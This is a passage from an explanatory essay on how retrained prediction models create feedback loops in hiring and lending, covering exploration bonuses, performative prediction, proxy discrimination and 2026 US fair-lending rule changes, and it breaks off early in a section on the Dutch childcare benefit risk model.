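Retraining can also make the estimate worse. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes a common approach that counts everyone the employer did not interview as a failure. In the example, this would lower B's estimate after one month from 1/10 to 1/110, or 0.9%. Another common approach trains the model to predict whom recruiters will interview. This provides a label for every applicant, but it treats the recruiter's decision as a measure of the applicant's ability. The paper cites earlier research that found both approaches tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

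*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) studies the same trap in a theoretical model of a hiring market. Employers in the model care only about their next hire and have to learn how workers' characteristics relate to skill. Even when the groups differ only slightly in size, employers often underestimate the minority indefinitely. Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy for hiring from the minority, or the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. They find that temporary measures work when the discrimination comes from a lack of data.

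The trap is rarely this complete in practice, because real models combine many features. If a master's degree predicts success in group A, the model will usually also raise the scores of applicants from group B who have one. A few of them may then get interviews and supply new evidence.

### Three rules on one firm's applications

Li and colleagues used data from a Fortune 500 company in the United States to test whether a screening model can escape this feedback loop. The company received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in areas such as data science and financial analysis. Its recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and it hired about 10% of those it interviewed. The researchers defined an applicant's quality as the chance that the company would hire them if it interviewed them.

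They compared the recruiters' choices with three rules:

- **Trained once.** The model learns from the interviews of 2016 and 2017 and then stays fixed.
- **Updated.** The model starts out the same, but after every 100 applicants it adds the outcomes of those it selected and retrains.
- **Updated with a bonus.** The model also retrains, but it gives extra points to applicants whose chances it is unsure of.

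The researchers applied the rules to applicants from January 2018 onward and had each rule select as many people as the recruiters did. The published paper leaves out the model trained once, but an earlier version, Li, Raymond and Bergman's *Hiring as Exploration* (2021), includes all three. The estimates changed somewhat between the versions:

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic, 2021 version | Hired if interviewed, 2021 version | Black or Hispanic, 2025 version | Hired if interviewed, 2025 version |
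|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 10% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model trained once | 2% | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| Updated model | 5% | 35% | 4.2% | 32% |
| Updated model with bonus | 24% | 33% | 24.3% | 27% |

About 13% of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. Their share was about a third as large among the applicants the updated model selected, and nearly twice as large among those selected by the model with the bonus. Retraining alone did not increase the bias. In the 2021 version, the updated model chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the fixed one, and its choices were more likely to succeed. But it still selected about half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did.

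The results for women were different. In the 2025 version, women made up 34% of the people the recruiters chose, 41% of those the updated model chose and 38% of those chosen with the bonus. So a group can be a minority in the training data without losing out, if the members the company interviewed succeeded often enough.

### How the bonus works

The third rule is an upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB. It ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chances instead of the most likely one. Each applicant's score is

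score = p̂ + α × B

Here p̂ is the predicted chance of being hired after an interview, B measures how unfamiliar the applicant's features are, and α sets how much unfamiliarity counts. Li and colleagues set α to 1.96, the usual value for a 95% confidence interval. They calculate B as

B = √((X − X̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (X − X̄)), where V = Σ (Xⱼ − X̄)(Xⱼ − X̄)ᵀ

X lists the applicant's features, and X̄ is the average list. V adds up how much the features vary across everyone in the training data. B is therefore large for someone who differs from the average in ways the model has rarely seen.

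With a single yes-or-no feature, such as a degree in theatre, V is n × q × (1 − q), where n is the number of people in the training data and q is the share who have the feature. If 50 of 1,000 people have it, V is 47.5. For an applicant with the degree, B is 0.95/√47.5 = 0.138, so the bonus is 1.96 × 0.138 = 0.27. For an applicant without it, the bonus is 0.014. A theatre graduate with a predicted chance of 10% therefore scores 0.37 and ranks above an applicant without the degree who has a predicted chance of 30% and scores 0.31.

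Suppose the company then interviews 150 more theatre graduates and the prediction remains 10%. The bonus falls to 0.13, so the next theatre graduate scores 0.23 and ranks below the ordinary applicant, who now scores 0.33. The bonus gives unfamiliar applicants a chance to prove the prediction wrong, but it shrinks as evidence accumulates. In the company's data, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants selected did not fall noticeably over the 16 months, which suggests their results did not lower the model's predictions.

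#### Hiding race or setting a quota

The model's features included race, ethnicity and sex, so the bonus could depend on them directly, which is legally risky in the United States. When the researchers removed these features, the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell from 24% to 14%, still higher than under the recruiters. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so including race had made Asian applicants look more familiar to the model. Without it, the model gave more weight to their less common degrees and work histories, and their bonuses increased. The quality of the selected applicants fell only slightly.

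The researchers also tried a model that had no bonus but had to select each racial group in proportion to its share of applicants. About 10% of the applicants it chose would have been hired, no better than the recruiters' rate. It had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every 100 applications, however many of them were strong candidates, while the model with the bonus could vary that number.

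#### When a group's prospects change

In a simulation, Li and colleagues gradually raised the success rate of Black applicants until all of them would have been hired after an interview. The model with the bonus was soon selecting almost only Black applicants. The updated model without the bonus adjusted much more slowly because it interviewed so few Black applicants. Retraining can therefore correct an underestimate of a group if the model keeps selecting some people from it, but qualified applicants are rejected in the meantime. When the researchers instead lowered a minority group's success rate, the model with the bonus sharply reduced the number it selected from that group.

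### Estimating outcomes that nobody recorded

The demographic results are fairly reliable because the company knew the race and sex of most applicants, whether or not it interviewed them. The hire rates are less certain because the company never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated these rates in three ways.

The simplest comparison used only the 2,275 people the company interviewed during the test period. The researchers built another model to predict recruiters' choices, then compared the top half of its ranking with the top half of the updated model's. The company had hired 16.7% of the people who were only in the updated model's top half and 7.5% of those who were only in the other model's top half. But if recruiters are good at spotting weak candidates, they reject most of them before the interview, so this comparison misses much of what recruiters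 contribute.

The estimates in the table come from inverse-probability weighting, the method that also corrects for patrols and for positions in a list. Suppose a model chooses 100 people. Recruiters would interview 40% of people like the first 80, and only 5% of people like the other 20. The company's records then contain about 32 interviews from the larger group and one from the smaller. If eight of the 32 were hired, and so was the one, the estimated number of hires is

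8/0.4 + 1/0.05 = 20 + 20 = 40

The estimated hire rate is 40%, and would have been 20% if that one person had failed the interview. The real study has many more interviews, so no individual matters this much. But the bonus favours unusual applicants, who tend to have the fewest comparable interviews. Li and colleagues describe their estimates over time as noisy, and found no statistically significant difference in quality between the two updated models.

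Weighting also assumes that recruiters do not act on useful information missing from the data, and that everyone a model selects had some chance of an interview. The first assumption is plausible here because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the résumé, although they did see some details the model lacked, such as the name of a university rather than only its ranking. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second is rarely reasonable, since people whom experts always reject never appear in the data. Li and colleagues found that no one the models selected had an estimated chance near zero, but those estimates also come from a model.

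The researchers' third method relied on the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could see quality that was missing from the data, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews. They did not, which supports the first assumption.

The researchers then looked at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. The company hired about 8.5% of those with high scores from the model with the bonus and 6.3% of those with low scores. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain this gap. The result is also weak evidence about applicants whom every recruiter would have rejected, for whom selective labels matter most.

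Newer statistical methods still need such assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) narrows down the answer but does not determine it when decision makers know more than the algorithm. To get a single answer, the paper has to assume that the recorded features account for who was selected and that everyone had a real chance of selection.

Even exact estimates would count any bias among the company's interviewers as a difference in applicant quality, because those interviewers decided who was hired. Performance ratings could provide a check, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had one.

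The rules were also never used in actual hiring. Suppose the model with the bonus would have selected 50 theatre graduates for interviews, but the company had interviewed only five of them. The model could learn only from those five, and if they were the best of the 50, it would overestimate the rest. Recruiters did not seem to pick out hidden talent, which makes this error less likely, but only a live trial could show whether it occurs.

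### Who pays for exploration

An employer that explores will hold some interviews it expects to go badly. In the 2025 estimates, the model with the exploration bonus produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the updated model, though by the end of the period the two models' choices were about equally good.

Other applicants also lose out, because the number of interviews is fixed. In the example with groups A and B, suppose that B's success rate really is 10%. If the employer moves 50 interviews from A to B to measure that rate, it gets five successes instead of 15. The 15 or so people from A who would have succeeded lose their chance without being told why.

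Those people could reasonably object that they lost a place because they resembled earlier applicants. But the ordinary ranking also depends on more than what the individual can do, since an applicant from B can lose a place because the employer has interviewed too few people like them.

Most applicants whom an employer selects for interviews in order to learn from the results would rather have an interview with a low chance of success than none, so exploration in hiring is easier to defend than sending police patrols to an area to gather information. However, these applicants spend time on interviews they are more likely to fail, and if the first few do badly, the model lowers its predictions for similar applicants who come later.

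Theoretical work measures these costs as regret, the total loss from not having made the best choice every time. A learner normally has to accept some regret to find out which choices are good. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that someone who can see another learner's choices and results may avoid almost all of it. The observer's regret stays below a fixed limit however long the process continues, including when the other learner uses UCB. An employer could therefore wait for a competitor to hire unfamiliar applicants and then recruit the kinds of people who did well, but if every employer waits, nobody collects the evidence.

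*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) examines whether serving one group can worsen an algorithm's results for another. It compares the minority's regret when an algorithm serves only the minority with its regret when the algorithm serves everyone. It proves that adding data from the majority can leave the minority worse off, even when a single policy would be best for both groups. It also proves that no algorithm can always do as well for the minority as the better of these two arrangements.

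*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) calls this kind of example "somewhat pathological" because it depends on ending the learning at a particular time. If learning continues indefinitely, no group ends up worse off because of another's presence. This is less reassuring for job applicants, who may apply to a company only once. The paper treats the remaining burden as something for groups to divide by bargaining, a choice about fairness that the algorithm's designer has to make.

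### Deployed tools in 2025 and 2026

Li and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 94% of employers in the United States, Britain and Germany used automated tools to filter or rank job applicants, a figure that includes simple checks against a list of requirements. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reported in May 2026 that companies were receiving nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. With more applicants for each interview, employers learn about a smaller share of them.

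Some tools appear to learn continuously from employers' choices, but others do not. Li and colleagues write that companies commonly train a model once and keep using it, and they found no report of a company using a bandit algorithm such as UCB to hire. HireVue's *AI for Hiring* (2025), a guide from one of the largest vendors, describes retraining as a deliberate step after an audit finds bias or poor predictions. Jobvite's *Transparency and Ethical Behavior in HR* says that its software looks for the people who best match the hiring team's preferences, but this does not show whether the model retrains on the team's decisions.

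Other vendors advertise systems that learn from feedback. FactoryFix's *Product Release Notes Fall 2025* (2025) announce a feature called "Train your AI recruiter with feedback". Noon's *Machine Learning in Recruitment* describes a system that shows candidates to a recruiter, records whom the recruiter advances or passes over, and adjusts the weight it gives to each feature. The recruiter's opinion becomes the label, so a candidate can count as a bad match without an interview. Candidates the system ranks too low to show get no label. These are marketing descriptions, and outsiders can seldom check them. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, based on a study of 18 vendors, found that the industry rarely discloses details of its methods.

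*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on a deployed tool. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role from random people in pymetrics' database. Because the positive examples were all current staff, a capable person whom the employer would have turned away could not be one of them, and might be among the negative examples.

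American regulators generally define adverse impact as a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate, with a gap larger than chance would explain. Across all jobs combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 90%, so there was no adverse impact overall. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of jobs and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. About 26% of applications from Black people were for jobs with adverse impact on Black applicants.

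These disparities arose even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before use. They are not proof of error or unlawful discrimination, because the data cannot show whether the rejected applicants would have done well. The data also do not show whether retraining made the disparities larger or smaller. But if an employer rebuilt a model using staff it had hired with the previous version, that version's selections would shape the new model's examples of success.

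When many employers use one vendor, mistakes may also be harder to discover. Normally, a good applicant underrated by one company can prove themselves at another. Pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% received no recommendations, more than chance would predict. But Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies.

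People rejected by some models would not necessarily be rejected by all of them. When the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, each person got a recommendation from at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only for jobs connected to their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

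*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that shared algorithms do not necessarily leave more people without work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten will be left without jobs whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. It is more likely that one algorithm is biased against a particular group than that 90 different ones all are, but separate algorithms can also exclude a group in many other ways. This argument is about how many people find jobs and does not solve the problem of missing evidence. If every firm rejects the same ten people, no firm will have the interview results that could show it was wrong about them.

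## Lending: decisions that change borrowers and new data that stand in for race

A lender, like an employer, never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. Lending also has two problems that complete records would not solve. The terms of a loan can affect whether the borrower repays it, so a retrained model learns from outcomes that the previous version helped cause. Lenders also keep finding new data about applicants, and these data can reveal a person's race even after the lender has removed race from its records.

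### How a prediction can help make itself true

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. On a three-year loan of $10,000, raising the annual rate from 10% to 20% adds about $49 to each monthly payment. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Performative Prediction* to introduce performative predictions, which change the outcome they are meant to predict. This is an outcome loop in Pagan and colleagues' classification.

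A one-line model shows what happens when the bank keeps retraining:

next estimate = a + e × current estimate

Here a is the default rate the bank would see if it predicted no defaults and charged interest accordingly, and e is the number of percentage points the default rate rises for each extra percentage point of predicted risk. The bank uses the default rate it observes in one round as its prediction for the next.

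Suppose the default rate is 10% when the bank expects no defaults (a = 10%), and rises by half a percentage point for each point added to the bank's estimate (e = 0.5). A bank that starts with an estimate of zero sees 10% of borrowers default, so it raises its interest rates. Then 15% default, then 17.5%, and the default rate eventually settles at 20%, because 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%. In general, it settles at a / (1 − e).

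A bank that starts with an estimate that is far too high ends up in the same place:

| Retraining round | Estimate starting at 0% | Estimate starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 18.75% | 21.25% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by e, so a wrong starting belief fades if e is below 1, though it may fade slowly. If the bank waits two years for each round of outcomes, a group it wrongly rated at 40% will still be slightly overcharged after eight years. The correction also requires the bank to keep lending to the group.

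A real difference between groups persists and grows. If e is 0.5 and a is 10% for one group and 12% for another, their default rates settle at 20% and 24%, so the gap widens from two points to four. With e = 0.8, it would widen to ten. A gap can also appear between groups with the same a. If a is 10% for both groups but one has less savings to cover higher payments, its e might be 0.6 instead of 0.5, and its default rate would settle at 25% instead of 20%.

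Ordinary tests would not reveal this, because at the stable point the predictions are correct for both groups. Competition would not necessarily help either, because a rival that charged the second group as if 20% would default would see 22% default (12% + 0.5 × 20%) and lose money.

To measure e, a bank would have to vary interest rates at random among similar borrowers. It can't separate cause from effect using its existing records, because the borrowers who paid high rates are mostly those the model had already scored as risky.

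The loop can also reduce the gap. If the bank responds to high predicted risk by offering a smaller loan or more time to repay, e may be negative. With e = −0.5, the two groups' default rates would settle at 6.7% and 8%, so the gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to 1.3.

### When retraining reaches a stable point

Real models have many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Perdomo and colleagues extend the analysis to such models using three quantities:

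- **Sensitivity (ε)** limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The researchers measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another if both were piles of earth.
- **Smoothness (β)** concerns the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change slightly.
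- **Strong convexity (γ)** means that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. A higher γ means a more sharply curved bowl.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, whatever model it starts from, if

ε < γ / β

Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. Low sensitivity and a smooth loss limit how much a new model can change the next round of training, and strong curvature keeps the lowest point of the loss from moving far in response. In the one-line model with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that e is below 1.

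The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that this guarantee no longer holds if any of the three assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining never settles. In a lending version, a bank offers a generous payment plan to a group only if it predicts that at least half will default. With the plan, everyone repays, so the next model predicts no defaults and the bank withdraws the plan. Everyone then defaults, so the next model predicts defaults and the bank brings the plan back.

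The problem in this example is the cut-off, because it allows a tiny change in the prediction to cause a large change in behaviour. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that there may be no stable point whenever decision makers act on a cut-off.

A sudden jump in default rates can also create more than one stable outcome. Suppose that 10% of borrowers default when the bank predicts a rate below 15%, but 30% default when it predicts a higher rate, because the payments become unaffordable. If the bank's first estimates for two identical groups are 12% and 20%, their default rates will settle at 10% and 30%. Both predictions will then be correct, so retraining will never close the gap. An error in the first estimate therefore fades only if default rates change gradually enough as the bank's prediction changes.

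Where borrowers respond strongly, a stable point can also be computationally hard to find, according to work that *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* summarises. Another recent result shows that a lender can still achieve approximate stability, however borrowers respond, by using a learning method whose average regret shrinks towards zero and choosing at random among all the model versions it has produced. But a lender that did this might offer identical applicants different rates by chance.

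The original conditions also exclude most neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters.

#### Applicants who adapt to the model

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation using the credit records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of the model's ten features to look less risky: how much of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans. Each time the bank retrained the model, applicants adjusted these features to suit the new version.

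Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants could make only small changes, but never converged when they could make large ones. The theoretical condition for convergence was stricter than necessary here. A second method, which made only one small adjustment to the model per round, also converged when applicants could make only small changes, even though no setting met that method's condition.

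The simulation kept fixed whether each person defaulted, so it provides evidence about people who adapt to a model but not about the interest-rate loop. It also did not compare protected groups.

### Why a stable point may be a bad one

At a stable point, no other model fits the current data better. But a different model would produce different data, and might fit those data better than the current model fits its own. Perdomo and colleagues show this with an example about predicting biased coin flips, which also applies to loans.

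Suppose there are two types of borrower. If the model had no influence, 60% of the first type and 40% of the second would repay. For each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50%, the true repayment rate shifts a quarter of a point in the same direction. Retraining settles at predictions of 63.3% and 36.7%, which match the true rates. The model with the lowest average squared error instead predicts 70% and 30%, five points further from 50% than the resulting true rates of 65% and 35%. Its error is lower because its predictions push the true rates further from 50%, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict.

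A bank that minimised its prediction error would therefore treat the second type worse than a bank that kept retraining its model. Neither measure of success includes the borrowers who default because of the predictions.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable model and the most accurate one are close if the data respond weakly enough to the model. If the response is stronger, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one available, even when retraining reliably leads to it.

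A bank's investment in a neighbourhood could follow this pattern. Suppose the bank lends an amount L, earns a return of z on each unit, and has costs of L²/2. Its profit is

z × L − L²/2

Lending helps local businesses, so the return z rises with the amount lent L (z = 0.8 × L). The bank's model treats the latest return as fixed, and for a fixed z the most profitable amount to lend is L = z. If the bank starts by lending 10, the return is 8, so it cuts its lending to 8. The return then falls to 6.4, so the bank lends 6.4, and its lending keeps shrinking toward zero.

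If it had kept lending 10, it would have made a profit of 8 × 10 − 50 = 30 every round. Instead it ends with no loans and no profit, the worst result of any constant amount. The sensitivity of 0.8 is low enough for the model to converge, so checking for convergence would not reveal a problem. These examples show what can happen, but not how often it happens in real lending.

### Fairness rules and later credit scores

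A bank might try to correct a disparity by requiring equal treatment of groups in its lending decisions. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied how such rules affect credit scores. A loan raises a borrower's score if they repay and lowers it if they default, so lending too much to a group can lower its average score.

Their simulation used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, with records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. The researchers assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a score and defaulting takes away 150. In one version, a default costs the bank four times as much as it earns from a repaid loan. The average results per loan are then:

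| Chance of repaying | Bank's gain, in units of profit on a repaid loan | Change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 80% | 0 | +30 |
| 70% | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 60% | −1.0 | −15 |
| 50% | −1.5 | −37.5 |

A bank that only wants profit stops lending when the chance of repayment falls below 80%. But loans raise borrowers' credit scores on average as long as the chance of repayment is above about 67%. A fairness rule that extends lending to people between these two thresholds therefore helps the group it is meant to benefit, but reduces the bank's profit. If the rule extends lending much further, the group's losses can outweigh its gains.

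Liu and colleagues compared three policies for Black and white applicants:

- **Maximum profit:** the bank lends wherever it expects to gain.
- **Equal lending rates:** the bank approves the same share of each group.
- **Equal opportunity:** among people who would repay, the bank approves the same share of each group.

When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, requiring it to approve the same share of Black and white applicants lowered the average credit score of Black people. White people made up 82% of the simulated population, so the bank lost less by approving more Black applicants than by approving fewer white applicants. The maximum-profit and equal-opportunity policies both raised the average score of Black people, by similar amounts.

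When a default lost the bank ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the policies lowered it. The bank then needed a repayment chance of about 91% to profit, so it lent more cautiously to everyone, and equal rates no longer led to too many loans.

Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity can also lower a group's average score, or give the group fewer loans than a bank that only maximises profit would. They suggest choosing the policy that raises the disadvantaged group's scores the most, within a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. This requires a good prediction of how loans will affect scores.

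The case for fairness rules is stronger if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay. The extra loans then go to people who are more likely to repay than the bank thinks, so the bank is less likely to lend too much. Selective labels can cause such an underestimate. Before adopting a rule, a bank would therefore need to know whether a group's low scores reflect a real risk of default or a lack of evidence.

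The researchers modelled only one round of lending, assumed that a refusal has no effect on a score, and did not observe how actual loans changed people's scores. If the bank then retrained on the new scores, a fall in a group's average could lead to fewer loans in the next round, and a rise could lead to more.

### New features that reveal race

Outcome loops arise even if the bank always uses the same features. The second mechanism begins when a retrained model receives new features, such as shopping habits or the type of phone an applicant uses, some of which may be proxies for race. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) discusses redundant encodings, which occur when other features contain the same information as a protected trait. Deleting the trait then changes little, because the model can infer it from those features.

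Several weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Suppose that 10% of applicants belong to group B, and that each of four features is three times as common in B as among everyone else. If the features are otherwise unrelated, each one an applicant has triples the odds that they belong to B. Those odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 3 to 9 with one feature, 9 to 9 with two, 27 to 9 with three and 81 to 9 with four.

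Suppose also that, among applicants with the same income and debts, 10% of group B default and 5% of everyone else. The best prediction for an applicant then rises with the number of features they have:

| Features the applicant has | Chance of belonging to group B | Predicted default risk |
|---|---|---|
| None known | 10% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 25% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 50% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 8.75% |
| 4 | 90% | 9.5% |

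With all four features, the prediction is almost the same as it would be if the model were given the applicant's group. One in ten people with these features is not in group B but gets the same high prediction.

In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue that proxy discrimination will grow as models improve and data become more plentiful. Removing the obvious proxies does little to stop it, they explain, because the model uses less obvious ones instead. If a bank deleted postcodes from one version of its model, the next version could get similar information from where applicants shop.

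Removing every feature that correlates with race is unrealistic, because useful features such as income also correlate with it. Barocas (2019) notes in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that there is no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation must be to cause concern, or how relevant a feature must be to justify using it despite the correlation.

More data can also make race less useful to the model. In the example, group B might default more often because its members have less savings. If the bank added savings to the model, group membership might no longer help predict default, in which case the four proxies would not improve the model's predictions. The effect of a new feature depends on whether it measures a cause of default or only helps identify who belongs to which group.

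A bank can test for redundant encodings by training a separate model to predict race from the features, but it needs to know the race of at least some applicants. Cofone's *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* describes the resulting legal paradox, in which a lender must ignore protected traits to avoid treating people differently because of them, but must consider those traits to avoid unequal effects. Cofone recommends altering the training data to reduce discrimination instead of just deleting the trait. A bank that continuously retrains its model would have to repeat both the test and the alteration whenever the data changed.

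### Better predictions of mortgage default

A better model can also widen a gap without new proxies. In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used US mortgage data to compare traditional statistical models of default with machine learning. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch to machine learning. In their model of a credit market, the switch also increased differences in interest rates, both between groups and within them.

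The researchers distinguish two possible causes. One is triangulation, in which the model infers race from other features. The other is flexibility, in which the model can fit more complicated relationships between the features and default.

Flexibility alone can widen a gap. For example, suppose default depends only on income, and there are 100 applicants at each of three levels. The true default rates are 12% for low incomes, 4% for middle incomes and 2% for high incomes. A traditional model that can only fit a straight line predicts 11%, 6% and 1%, while a flexible model predicts all three rates correctly.

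Suppose 60 of the 300 applicants belong to a minority, of whom 40 have low incomes, ten middle incomes and ten high incomes. Under the flexible model, the minority's average predicted risk rises from 8.5% to 9%, while the average for everyone else falls from 5.38% to 5.25%. The model does not infer anyone's group, and its predictions are more accurate than before.

One way to separate the two causes is to give the traditional model each borrower's race. If machine learning's only advantage were that it could infer race, that advantage would then disappear. Fuster and colleagues compared models with and without race and concluded that the changes in interest rates came mainly from flexibility.

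This result suggests that removing proxies would leave most of the effect in the study's data. Proxies could still do harm elsewhere, since a lender that adds shopping or phone data gives its model more ways to infer race than a standard mortgage application does. The study also compares two kinds of model rather than following one lender through repeated retraining.

The training data also cover only mortgages lenders approved, at interest rates lenders set. If high rates caused some of the defaults, a more accurate model would learn that pattern too.

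### Applicants with little credit history

New data can also help people lenders would otherwise reject. Someone who has never borrowed may have a thin credit file, with too little information to show whether they are likely to repay. Recent immigrants and young people often have this problem.

Suppose that 100 people with thin credit files apply for loans. Sixty have a 4% chance of default and 40 have a 24% chance, but the bank cannot tell them apart. Their average risk is 12%, so a bank that accepts a risk of at most 8% rejects them all. If records of rent payments distinguish the two groups, the bank can approve the 60 safer applicants. If people from a minority are more likely to have thin files, using these records may give more of them access to credit, even if the records correlate with race.

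The benefit is uneven because the other 40 applicants now look riskier. If another lender with a higher limit had been willing to lend to all 100 at the same rate, the change would hurt those 40. The bank may also need some exploration to learn how rent payments relate to loan repayment among people with thin files.

*The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* cites several studies in which deleting records of past defaults led the people concerned to borrow more. According to the paper, the effect on everyone else depends on which borrowers lenders can no longer tell apart. If a bank can't distinguish 20 people with a 25% risk of default from 80 people with a 5% risk, it will estimate a 9% risk for all 100. The 20 will then pay less and the 80 will pay more, and some of the 80 may belong to the group the deletion was meant to help.

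### US fair-lending rules in 2026

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which means a seemingly neutral practice has an unequal effect without adequate justification. A bank that deliberately used postcodes to exclude Black applicants would commit disparate treatment. If a retrained model began to rely on a proxy for race without anyone intending it, an affected borrower would more naturally claim disparate impact.

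*Big Data and Discrimination* (2019) explained that borrowers could bring disparate-impact claims about credit pricing under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Housing Act. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed its position on such claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its new rule, in force since 21 July, removes the "effects test", the basis for disparate-impact claims in Regulation B, which implements the Act, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

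According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), the CFPB reasons that the act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a trait, and that this phrase does not cover an action's effects. It is unclear whether courts will agree, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The rule does not amend the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, or state laws against discrimination.

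In August the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Lenders that retrain their models therefore face less pressure from federal regulators to check for unequal effects that nobody intended.

The CFPB's rule also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders can use to reach groups with poor access to credit. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that it practically eliminates these programmes at for-profit lenders. The programmes could also have served as exploration, because they produce repayment records for people whom ordinary models might reject.

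On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued the CFPB in federal court over the changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It is the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

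## Childcare benefits in the Netherlands: a self-learning risk score

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications for childcare benefit an official should examine before payment. A lender can use a model to decide whom to lend to, but a benefits office has to pay everyone who qualifies, so it usually uses models to decide whom to check. Selective labels are a problem here too, because the authority found out whether an application was correct mainly by examining it.

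Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for childcare, and about 583,000 Dutch households receive it. The tax authority's benefits office paid it in advance and recovered any excess later. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often over small mistakes such as a missing signature, and demanded large repayments at once. The scandal brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021. Amnesty focuses on the risk-scoring model but does not attribute all the harm to it.

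The best evidence on how the model worked comes from the Dutch Data Protection Authority's July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, and from documents the finance ministry later sent to parliament.

### How the model chose applications

According to the ministry's data protection assessment (Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021)), the model was a scorecard. Training divided each feature into ranges, such as distances of more or less than 25 kilometres between home and childcare. It kept the features that helped to separate correct from incorrect past applications, and used logistic regression to give each range a number of points. An application's score was the sum of its points, and a higher score meant a higher risk of error.

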